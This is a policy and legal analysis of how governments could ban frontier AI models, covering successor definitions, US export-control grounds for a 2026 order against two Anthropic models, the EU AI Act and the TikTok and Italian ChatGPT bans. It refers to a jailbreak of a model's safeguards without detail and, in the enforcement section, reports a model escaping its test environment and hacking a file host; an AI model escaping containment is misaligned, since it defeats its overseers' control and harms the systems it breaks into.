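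The order would bind a cloud provider that runs the banned model for its developer, and a partner company that sells access under its own brand, as soon as they knew of it. It would not bind somebody who downloaded the weights last year and works alone, even though their copy fits the description of a modified model. It also would not bind a foreign laboratory that had secretly distilled a hosted model, because the laboratory isn't acting together with the developer. The rule on distillation would therefore do little about the people who worried officials most in June.

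The Secretary may be able to reach some of these people individually. The bill defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model could arguably meet that definition, and the Secretary could then issue it a separate order. This might work against a few known companies, but the Secretary can't serve orders on thousands of anonymous downloaders.

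There are good reasons not to bind third parties automatically. Many would never hear of the order, and heavy penalties for people who didn't know they were breaking the law would be unfair. But a derivatives clause, however broad, does not by itself recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The bill's definition of an affiliate needs a small correction. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, it would include a subsidiary of a developer's subsidiary but might not include a subsidiary the developer owns directly. A court would probably interpret the definition to cover both, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

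### Successors and clones in app bans

Governments have already had to deal with renamed and copied products when they banned apps.

The US TikTok statute names a company and also defines a category. President Biden signed it on 24 April 2024 as part of an emergency spending law, according to Thompson Hine's *President Biden Signs Law That Includes Provisions to Ban TikTok* (2024). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *21st Century Peace through Strength Act, Division D* (2024). The named part covers any website or app operated by ByteDance or TikTok. It also covers those operated by their subsidiaries or successors, if a foreign adversary controls them, and by any entity that one of these companies owns or controls. The definition depends on who operates the app, so the law would still cover TikTok under a new name.

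The category covers other social media companies controlled by a foreign adversary, such as a company in which investors from that country hold at least 20%. The company must have more than a million monthly users, and the President must determine, after a public notice and a report to Congress, that it is a significant threat to national security. Sites that mainly carry product, business or travel reviews are exempt. If a court struck down the part of the ban that names ByteDance, the President could still try to reach the company through this category.

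That design suits a danger that comes from ownership. A sale that ended the foreign control would also end the ban. Fable 5's alleged danger came from its abilities, which a sale would not change. A ban on everything Anthropic makes would have been too broad, since it would also have removed much weaker models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Naming the company works even less well for an open-weight model, because anyone can run it.

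People can download DeepSeek's models and run them without the company's app. The annual US defence law for 2026 bans DeepSeek in two sections, which define the scope differently. The Defense Department's ban, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, applies to "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed. The intelligence agencies' ban, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, applies to "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service".

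Suppose an American cloud company runs DeepSeek's weights inside its own chat program. The law's DeepSeek ban for the Defense Department covers the program, because DeepSeek developed the model in it. The same law's DeepSeek ban for the intelligence agencies arguably doesn't, because the program is neither DeepSeek's application nor a successor to it. The second ban's wording would make sense if Congress feared only that the app would send data to China, but it is inadequate if Congress also distrusted the model's answers.

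The Defense Department's ban also covers AI from DeepSeek's parent company, High Flyer, and from any company that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. Freshfields, a law firm, warns that contractors will have to investigate where their AI came from and who owns its developer. A contractor can look up a 20% stake in company records, but may struggle to find out whether High Flyer has "supported" a company. For other AI companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the law only requires the Secretary of Defense to consider a ban.

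Neither section defines "successor". Congress Docket's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) describes an earlier bill that covered successor apps only if they came from High Flyer or a company High Flyer owns. That limit makes the term easier to apply, but an unrelated company could adapt DeepSeek's weights and escape the ban.

On 29 June 2020, India's government blocked 59 apps listed by name in an appendix, including TikTok, WeChat and the document scanner CamScanner (Press Information Bureau, *Government of India Bans 59 mobile apps*, 2020). All the apps appeared to be Chinese, but the press release didn't mention China, according to Linklaters' *India Chinese apps banned as border tensions rise*. The list therefore gave officials no general category to apply to new apps. About a month later, the government blocked 47 more, many of them clones or "lite" versions of apps on the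 first list.

Like a lite app, a compressed model offers most of the same service under a slightly different name. India's approach worked tolerably because each clone needed users, so officials could find it in the app stores. They could also find a few hosted models. But with open weights, a new copy can appear every hour, and its users may never advertise it.

A good definition of "successor" for AI models would combine these approaches. It would cover any model made by changing the banned model's weights, whoever made it. It would also cover any model that the banned model's developer or its affiliates offer as a replacement, unless testing shows that it lacks the dangerous ability. Enforcing the ban would then require evidence of ancestry only when a model came from someone else.

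### Which acts to forbid

The June letter required a licence to "export, re-export, or transfer" the models, terms that describe little of how people use AI. The FRONTIER Act is clearer because it separates development, deployment and internal use, any of which the Secretary can suspend. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. It doesn't define development or internal use, so an order that restricts either should describe the restricted conduct in detail.

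What a ban should forbid depends on the danger. If officials fear that the weights will spread, they can forbid publishing or transferring them and leave the hosted service running. If a jailbreak makes public access dangerous, they can suspend that access but let vetted partners continue. If a model might escape its developer's control, the ban should limit internal use, because the danger exists before any customer uses the model.

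The bill explicitly lets the Secretary issue partial orders, which restrict only particular people, purposes or channels of access. The public could reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's apps, its developer platform and three outside cloud providers, so a ban on the apps alone would have left the other channels open. When India banned 59 apps, it avoided this gap by prohibiting their use on both mobile and non-mobile services, as AZB & Partners' *Applications Blocked on Security Apprehensions* (2020) explains.

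The Secretary can also make a restriction depend on whether the developer has particular safeguards or security measures. For example, an order could forbid the public release of a model unless it has a working cyber classifier. The developer would know what to fix and could choose how to fix it.

An order that permits a model only behind safeguards is difficult to write. If it requires a particular classifier, the developer can comply by installing it, even if users soon learn to get around it. No developer can meet a requirement that nobody be able to bypass the safeguards. The best option is to require a result that testers can measure, such as blocking a given set of attacks at a given rate, though a skilled attacker may use a method outside the set. The order must also forbid releasing the model's weights, because conditions about filters are useless once the weights are public.

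Drafters should be careful about forbidding updates. The TikTok statute makes it unlawful for app stores and hosting companies to help maintain or update the app, which puts pressure on the app by letting it deteriorate. A similar rule for AI could stop a developer from fixing the safeguard flaw that led to the ban. The statute exempts services a company needs to comply with it, but a model ban needs a more explicit exemption for work on safeguards, security and testing.

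### People the ban should leave alone

The June letter applied to every "foreign person". Harvard Law Review explains that this term includes organisations from outside the United States and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. That is much broader than the legal provision Lutnick cited, which concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries such as China and Russia. The term would cover the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

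The order made no exception for harmless work either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for the company's protein experts and yielded strong candidates for nine of 14 target proteins. Any foreign employee working on such research lost access, even though a hole in a cybersecurity filter is no reason to stop it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that the order, which was meant to stop cyberattacks, had hurt cyber defenders.

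Lutnick's second letter fixed some of this for the organisations listed in its annex. The letter, as quoted by Semafor, also covered their foreign employees. Otherwise, an American bank on the list could have used Mythos 5, but a British engineer in its security team could not have. The exemption still had gaps, because many organisations hire outside security firms, whose foreign staff are not the organisations' own employees.

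The second letter covered only Mythos 5. Read literally, it let Anthropic's foreign staff use that version, which has fewer safeguards, from 26 June, but not Fable 5, whose safeguards the government wanted fixed. The two have the same weights, so the distinction gave no protection. An exemption for the developer's staff should cover every configuration of the model.

A drafter can create exemptions by narrowing the definition of the forbidden act, listing approved users, or letting officials grant waivers case by case. The FRONTIER Act takes the first approach for outside testers. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment, so testers could keep working under an order that suspends only deployment. The exemption applies immediately, without an application. But a developer could abuse it by giving thousands of customers a "test version", so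 the law should limit the number of testers or require the developer to register them. The exemption also doesn't protect the developer's own safety team if the Secretary suspends internal use.

A list like Lutnick's annex suits defenders, because officials can check each organisation and remove any that misuses its access. But it favours large institutions the government already knows, and may leave out a small company that maintains widely used software. Waivers are the slowest option. The Defense Department's DeepSeek ban allows them case by case for scientific research, national security testing, military operations and critical functions, and the Secretary must take steps to reduce the risk of each one. Case-by-case review is reasonable when an agency has a month to remove a product from its systems, but it would have been little use to Anthropic's customers, who were working with a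 model and lost it in a single evening.

The developer's safety staff and government testers should be automatically exempt from the ban, since any repair depends on them. Officials should prepare a list of exempt defenders before an emergency and give others a quick way to join it. Waivers can cover the remaining cases. Where possible, everyone on the list should use the model on the provider's servers, because a defender who receives the weights can pass them on.

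### Redrafting the June order

The government seems to have had two worries in June, a jailbreak of Fable 5 and a China-linked group's suspected access to Mythos. One order could not address both well. Two narrower ones might have read as follows:

> **Fable 5.** Anthropic may not offer Claude Fable 5 to the general public unless its safeguards block the technique in Annex 1 in at least 99% of CAISI's tests. "Claude Fable 5" includes any model made by changing its weights, and any model Anthropic offers in its place. This order does not restrict Anthropic's staff, government testers or evaluators registered with CAISI.

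> **Mythos 5.** Anthropic may not give access to Claude Mythos 5 to any organisation in Annex 2, or to any organisation in which an Annex 2 organisation holds a stake of 20% or more.

Anthropic reports the 99% rate for the classifier it eventually trained. It might have met the condition much sooner with a cruder measure. Fable 5 already sent risky requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent every request to look for flaws in code there too while it worked on a better measure. Programmers would have found this annoying, but hundreds of millions of people could have kept using the model for everything else. The order on Mythos 5 would have cut off the suspected group and let the other partners continue their repairs.

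These drafts have weaknesses too. Annex 1 describes one technique, so it would not cover a user who found a different one. Annex 2 works only if officials know whom they suspect and are willing to tell Anthropic. Neither order covers the rival models that, by Anthropic's account, could already produce the same results. The government would have needed a threshold rule, or a letter to each rival developer, to cover those models.

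## Finding a legal power that fits

A court can strike down even a well-drafted order if no law gave officials the power to issue it. Few governments have a law written for stopping the release of an AI model, so a government that has to act within days will probably use a power that legislators wrote for something else. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export law.

A legal power written for another purpose may not cover what officials want to stop. The company can use the mismatch to challenge the order, and the order may miss part of the danger. Because export law restricts foreigners, the June letter left every American free to use Fable 5, including any criminal who had learned the jailbreak. Americans lost the model only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) points out that Anthropic changed its privacy policy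 during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship. If Anthropic can now check nationality reliably, the same letter would cut off foreign users but leave Americans able to use the jailbreak.

### The two grounds in the June letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, has regularly sent is-informed letters requiring licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds.

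| | 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) | 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of law | Act of Congress | Commerce Department regulation |
| What it covers | Emerging technology that the government has identified as essential to national security | Any item subject to the export regulations |
| What officials must find | That the technology qualifies, through a set process | An "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve foreign military intelligence |
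| Countries | No fixed list | A short list that includes China, Russia and Iran |

The first ground is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the Secretary of Commerce to control emerging technologies. It also allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export" (U.S. Code), which is what an is-informed letter does.

But this power covers only technology that the government has already identified. The Defense, Energy and State Departments must take part in identifying it, and the public must have a chance to comment. Anthropic had released the two models only three days before the letter arrived, so Commerce can't have held a public comment period on them. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether his department had followed this process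 and, if not, on what basis it had bypassed it.

Commerce could answer that the process identifies technologies rather than products, so advanced AI as a whole might already qualify. In 2018, the department asked for public comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, but it would have to point to a later decision that identified AI as one. Calling the control "interim" wouldn't solve the problem either, because the Act allows interim controls only on technology that has been through the process.

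The second ground is a BIS regulation that carries out another instruction in the 2018 Act, to control support for foreign military intelligence services. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence "end user" or "end use".

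An end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation in a listed country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. End use covers only work such as developing, operating or repairing items on the US munitions list, or in certain other military categories, to support such an organisation. If a GRU officer used Fable 5 to break into a hospital's computers, that might not be a military-intelligence end use, but the GRU would still be an end user. Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' offensive abilities give the government's finding some factual basis.

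### Whether a model counts as technology

The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A model's weights fit this definition best, because nobody can run the model without them. Rozenshtein describes them as "the actual technology item itself". Commerce would have a fairly strong legal basis for requiring Anthropic to get a licence before copying the weights to a server abroad.

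However, the letter controlled the "model" without identifying the item that the model was necessary to develop, produce or use. The regulations mention "models" as a form of technology, but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before anyone could have meant a model like Fable 5.

Commerce could instead classify the model as software. That would cover a copy sent abroad, but it would weaken the order inside the United States. As Harvard Law Review explains, the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, which programmers write and read. It excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. If a court decided that weights were more like object code, Commerce could not use the deemed-export rule to keep Anthropic's foreign engineers in California from accessing them.

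### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose an accountant in Toronto asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet formula. The request goes to a server in the United States, which sends back a corrected formula. The model's weights never leave the server, but in its letter, Commerce treated this kind of exchange as an export of the model.

BIS had long taken the opposite view of ordinary software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, BIS's position was that a company could let people abroad use software on an American server without exporting anything, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* lists opinions on cloud computing from January 2009 and January 2011, and the bureau reaffirmed its position in 2014. The opinions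 were still on its website at the end of June 2026.

The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country support the same conclusion. Harvard Law Review quotes a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answer but not its weights or design.

The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to get much of what the weights would have given it. The 2018 Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, also sets a policy of regulating the release of critical technologies to foreigners "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". A court that relied heavily on this policy might decide that it doesn't matter whether the technology is transferred through the weights or through a large number of the model's answers.

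But the treatment of object code counts against this argument. The rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The accountant's corrected formula conveys almost nothing about how to build Fable 5. The risk of distillation might justify limits on heavy users or a ban on a suspected laboratory, but it is a poor reason to call every answer an export.

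Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes a more practical case for the order. If officials think a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is a sensible way to use a power the government has, but the accountant's formula isn't an export, however urgent the situation.

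Rozenshtein suggests a better theory, which treats the model's answer as the controlled item instead of the model. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user information necessary to build or use a controlled hacking tool, that answer might be "technology". The user would plainly have received it, so Commerce wouldn't need to show that access to the model was a release. The theory is also consistent with BIS's older opinions, because they never covered users who received controlled technology.

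The June letter didn't use this theory. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer, and didn't say which controlled items the answers might help someone build. Most answers are as harmless as the accountant's formula. To ban all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones, a point the two sides disputed. The theory would also apply to any other company's model that gave the same dangerous answer, so it would support a general rule better than a ban on two named models.

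Commerce kept its own legal theory even as it relaxed the order. The 26 June letter, which Axios quotes, lifted the licence requirement for exports of Mythos 5 to listed organisations, "including deemed exports and reexports". Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and a customer sued only a week before Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls.

### Whether a rule about listed countries supports a worldwide ban

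The military-intelligence regulation doesn't list Canada, and the accountant doesn't work for a foreign army. Commerce would answer that the regulation covers the listed countries' intelligence services wherever they are, and that a Chinese officer can open an account under a Canadian name. If Anthropic can't tell who its users are, every account carries some risk of diversion. This worry is more than theoretical, because a China-linked group was suspected of reaching Mythos through a partner.

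Even so, the regulation allows licence requirements only for "specific exports". If uncertainty about users' identities were enough, BIS could restrict almost any online product in any country, and the list of countries would have little purpose. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

The regulation's licensing procedure is also meant for a much narrower order, one covering dealings with organisations like the GRU. An applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and officials start from a presumption of refusal. Anthropic would have had to apply under this procedure even to serve a hospital in Denmark.

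The first ground is a better basis for a worldwide requirement because it has no fixed list of countries. The Secretary must still consider existing lists of restricted countries and the technology's likely uses and users, but a worldwide requirement could be lawful if the government had first identified the technology through the proper process. Without that step, Commerce would have to rely on the military-intelligence regulation for an order much broader than the regulation seems to allow.

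### Whether the exception for published software applies

The export regulations don't cover software that is already widely available to the public. Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exception for Fable 5, according to Harvard Law Review, because anyone could sign up for the model. The exception is harder to apply to Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

Commerce would reply that Anthropic had never published either model, because customers could ask questions but couldn't copy the weights or pass them on. This is a strong answer, but it undermines the claim that access is an export. Access is an export only if customers receive the model by using it, and in that case Anthropic had already given Fable 5 to the public. Commerce could avoid this contradiction by arguing that only certain answers are controlled, as Rozenshtein suggests.

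Under the first ground, the Secretary also may not control technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title of the U.S. Code, which protects "informational materials" such as publications and films. The statute Lutnick cited includes this limit, although Harvard Law Review treats it as a feature of sanctions law that the export regulations lack. Whether the limit protects a model's answers is an open question.

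The exception for published software matters most with open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights without restrictions, the export regulations generally don't cover them, so an export order would have to come before the release.

### Other powers the government might have borrowed

Sanctions law covers online services more clearly, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict certain cloud-based services to Russia. But according to Harvard Law Review, sanctions law probably would not have supported the June order either, because it protects informational materials and has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. A related emergency order on information technology targets imports from foreign adversaries, whereas Anthropic was supplying an American service to foreigners.

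Commerce could also have published a general control based on models' technical features. Mayer Brown mentions 0Y521, a temporary category of the department's control list, as a possible place for such a control. Unlike the secret June letter, a listing would have let every developer read the criteria, and it might have settled whether a model is a controlled item. But a listing controls exports of the item, so Commerce would still have had to show that answering a prompt exports the model.

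### The 2025 rule on weights and the Remote Access Security Act

Commerce had already written a rule that covered model weights, the part of a model that export law fits best. The outgoing Biden administration issued it, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. According to a BIS summary, the rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations. Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts.

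BIS never enforced the rule but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the list entry for model weights. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained a control on weights that his department had promised not to enforce. That control could have helped keep Fable 5's weights in the country, but it would not have cut off customers who used the model through an app.

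The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's access, over a network, to a controlled item in another location. The Secretary would first have to determine that the item's use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the bill as with the Senate Banking Committee as of June 2026.

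Critics of the June letter cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used, since the House saw a need to grant it. The government could reply that legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about existing law. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, says the bill would "clarify" the bureau's authority. A vote in one chamber in 2026 also can't change what Congress enacted in 2018. The older opinions are stronger evidence against the letter because Commerce itself took the opposite view in them.

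The House bill would only partly fix the June letter. It adds remote access to ten sections of the 2018 Act but not to § 4817, so the letter's first ground would still cover only exports, re-exports and transfers. The military-intelligence regulation uses the same three terms, so BIS would have to amend it as well. A future Secretary would do better to write a new regulation under the general power the bill creates.

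The Senate version may help even less. It extends controls to remote access "through cloud infrastructure", according to the Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). IAPS considers the bill's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. A hosted model is a finished service rather than rented computing power, so a narrow definition could exclude it.

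BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, relies on a more conventional kind of export, the shipment of chips abroad. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows but doesn't entirely overturn the bureau's old position on remote access. Because the rule concerns the computing power used to train and run models, it doesn't settle whether a foreign customer may use an American company's finished model.

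### The EU's purpose-built power

The European Union has a power written for AI models. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission doesn't have to show that anything crossed a border or that a foreign military might benefit.

Any request under Article 93 must be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask a developer to meet its duties under the Act or to reduce a risk. It can ask for risk reduction only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The article doesn't repeat this condition for restrictions, withdrawals and recalls, although they are more drastic. A developer would surely argue that a recall can't be necessary on weaker evidence.

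The Act sets out steps the Commission can take before it requests a measure. It can demand documents, and if these don't show whether the developer is complying, it can test the model. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This procedure would have suited the Fable 5 jailbreak, because the Commission could have accepted Anthropic's new classifier as a binding commitment.

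Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 93 became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act. The Commission doesn't appear to have used the power to restrict or recall a model, although its spokesman raised the possibility in September.

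The power has gaps that drafters elsewhere shouldn't copy. It concerns models on the EU market, so it is poorly suited to a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, where a recall can mean disabling use, but not for models. A company told to recall a model might reasonably be unsure whether to switch off only its own service or also get customers to delete their copies. Article 93 also has no emergency timetable of its own, and nobody yet knows whether the Commission could act on a serious jailbreak within a day.

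### What to check before relying on an existing power

A drafter should first describe, in one plain sentence, what an ordinary user will no longer be able to do, and then find the words in the law that forbid it. For the June order, the sentence might be "An accountant in Toronto may not send prompts to Fable 5". The closest words in the export regulations are "export" and "release", but BIS had explained for years why they didn't cover the remote use of software. Companies will have relied on an agency's past guidance, so if it contradicts a planned order, the agency should publicly withdraw the guidance and explain why before an emergency.

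The law also requires certain steps before anyone can use the power, and officials can often complete the slow ones in advance. Commerce could run the identification process now, including the public comment period, for a category such as models above a stated level of cyber ability. It could then send a letter about a particular model within hours, with a much better claim to the first ground.

The order should cover only what the officials' finding supports. If they have evidence about one suspected group, a licence requirement for that group is easier to defend than one for every foreigner. They should also put the legally doubtful parts in a separate order. The June letter applied the same restriction to moving the weights abroad and to answering a foreigner's question. Two letters would have let a court strike down the restriction on answers and leave the one on weights in place.

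Drafters can also check whether a power fits by imagining a company that obeys the order perfectly. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality on 12 June, it could have obeyed the order and an American attacker could still have used the jailbreak. A drafter who noticed this in advance would have known that export law could deal with the suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but that the jailbreak needed a power that also covered users at home. If no such power exists, officials can ask the developer to limit the release voluntarily, as they did with GPT-5.6, while they ask the legislature to create one.

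## Enforcing a ban on hosted models and apps

Once officials have the legal power to ban a model, they have to decide who must carry out the ban. While the model's weights are still on its provider's servers, officials can address the order to the developer, a cloud company, an app store, an internet provider or the model's users.

### Choosing the enforcement point

| Enforcement point | What it can see | What it can stop | What it misses |
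|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Accounts, payments, requests and answers | All use of the model, or one customer's use | Customers who hide who they are |
| Cloud host | Who rents its servers, and individual accounts if it also resells the model | Any copy on its own servers | Copies on another company's servers |
| App store | Downloads and updates | New installations and updates | The website, and apps already on people's phones |
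| Internet provider | Which sites its customers connect to | Connections to listed sites | Traffic through a VPN |
| Business customer | Which of its staff and software use the model | Use inside its own organisation | Everyone else |
| Individual user | Their own use | Their own use | Anyone who ignores the ban |

A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a person's internet traffic through another server, often in another country. The internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN, and the user appears to the website to be where that server is.

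The developer is the best enforcement point whenever the government can reach it, because it can switch a model off for everyone, close one suspicious account, or stop its own staff from using the model. Removing an app from a store would not have stopped OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from escaping its test environment and hacking into Hugging Face, the file host, a case cited in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

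The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anthropic already had this ability in June 2026 and used it within five hours. The bill would make sure that other developers have it too, and would let officials slow a system down before cutting off all users.

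When a developer shuts off a model, some customers may still be able to reach it. Businesses often use a model through their own sales software, coding tools and automated agents, some of which update to the newest version automatically. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to find every such connection and check whether an outside provider could keep sending requests to a suspended model. An order should therefore bind the cloud companies that resell a model as well as its developer. Checks by business customers are a useful backup, but officials can't expect thousands of them to find every connection in one evening.

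The other enforcement points matter most when the developer is abroad and rejects the government's authority. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy. Removing an app makes it harder for new users to find but doesn't switch off the model.

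### How the TikTok ban went unenforced

The US TikTok statute of 2024 is the best-known attempt to ban a popular online service through the companies it depends on. It puts duties on app stores and hosting companies but not on users. A company that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user it helps to reach the app. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty was about $850 billion, more than any company could pay.

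The ban was due to start on 19 January 2025 unless TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. According to Fortune (2025), the Biden administration, which would leave office the day after the deadline, had already decided not to enforce the ban. Its press secretary said that enforcement would fall to the next administration. A Tech Policy Press timeline records TikTok's reply that this was not enough, and that the app would go offline unless the government gave its "most critical service providers" a definite assurance that the ban would not be enforced.

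TikTok took itself offline just before midnight on 18 January and disappeared from the app stores. The next morning, a day before taking office, Donald Trump promised to pause enforcement, and the service came back (Michigan Public (2025)) after about half a day offline.

These events suggest that Congress chose its enforcement points well. TikTok could have defied a ban addressed to it alone, but it could not run without hosting companies, and a vague statement from the outgoing administration did not reassure them. Apple and Google were even more cautious and kept the app out of their stores until mid-February, after the Attorney General had written to them.

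On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Attorney General to take no action to enforce the TikTok ban for 75 days (Sherman, 2025, *Donald Trump issues order to pause TikTok ban for 75 days*). He signed four more orders that year, the last of which gave TikTok's owners until late January 2026 to complete a sale, according to the encyclopedia article *Efforts to ban TikTok in the United States*.

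The companies serving TikTok were relying on a promise that a later president could break. The think tank Brookings says that courts sometimes protect people who followed official advice in good faith, but rarely protect large companies with expert lawyers. Akamai, which helps deliver TikTok's videos, warned investors in a February filing that it could not be sure of escaping liability.

The sale closed on 22 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Seals Deal to Operate in the US After Years of Drama* (2026) names three managing investors in the new American company: Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to PolitiFact, just under the 20% stake at which the law can treat a company as foreign-controlled. User data would stay in Oracle's cloud. The president had formally determined that this structure was a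 "qualified divestiture", the kind of sale the law requires, according to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee.

Supporters of the ban can argue that it worked, because ByteDance gave up most of its American business, which it would have been very unlikely to do without a threat. But a writer for Tech Policy Press (2026) argues that the deal reproduced the problems it was supposed to solve. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees the refusal to enforce the law and the letters promising not to prosecute as an attack on the rule of law.

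The law's credibility seems to have suffered, whatever the merits of the sale. The deal closed 368 days after the deadline, and during that year the written penalty had little effect on companies that trusted the president not to collect it. A company facing a similar law in future has good reason to consider what the president wants before what the statute requires. The damage did not extend to every federal order. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 letter at once, but in that case the administration making the threat plainly wanted to carry it out.

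A ban on AI models could avoid part of this problem by setting a penalty that officials might actually collect. The Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which would have come to $368 million over the TikTok delay. A large technology company could pay that, so the fine is believable, but the company might also treat it as a cost of business. A penalty that rises each month would put more pressure on the company. Congress could also let the president pause enforcement only once, for a fixed period, with published reasons. Someone outside the administration would still need to bring a case if the president ignored that limit. The TikTok orders instead directed the Attorney General to protect the executive branch's exclusive power to enforce the law.

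### What happened when Italy banned ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 because of privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Neighbouring countries kept access throughout, so economists could compare them with Italy.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April. Their estimate of the ban's effect was the change in Italy minus the change in the other three countries:

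(Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all four countries, such as the approach of Easter. The table gives the results for two measures, the chance that a programmer recorded any productive activity on a given day and the chance that they closed an "issue" (a listed bug or task).

| Programmers | Usual chance of output | Effect of the ban | Usual chance of closing an issue | Effect of the ban |
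|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 points, not significant | 1.4% | −0.45 points |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 points, weak evidence | 0.9% | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 points, not significant | 2.0% | −0.8 points, weak evidence |

The ban had no clear effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers, identified by their newer accounts, became about 10% more likely to record output for two working days, after which the effect shrank. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix, or it may have been distracting them. But the fall in closed issues suggests that the ban made some routine work harder.

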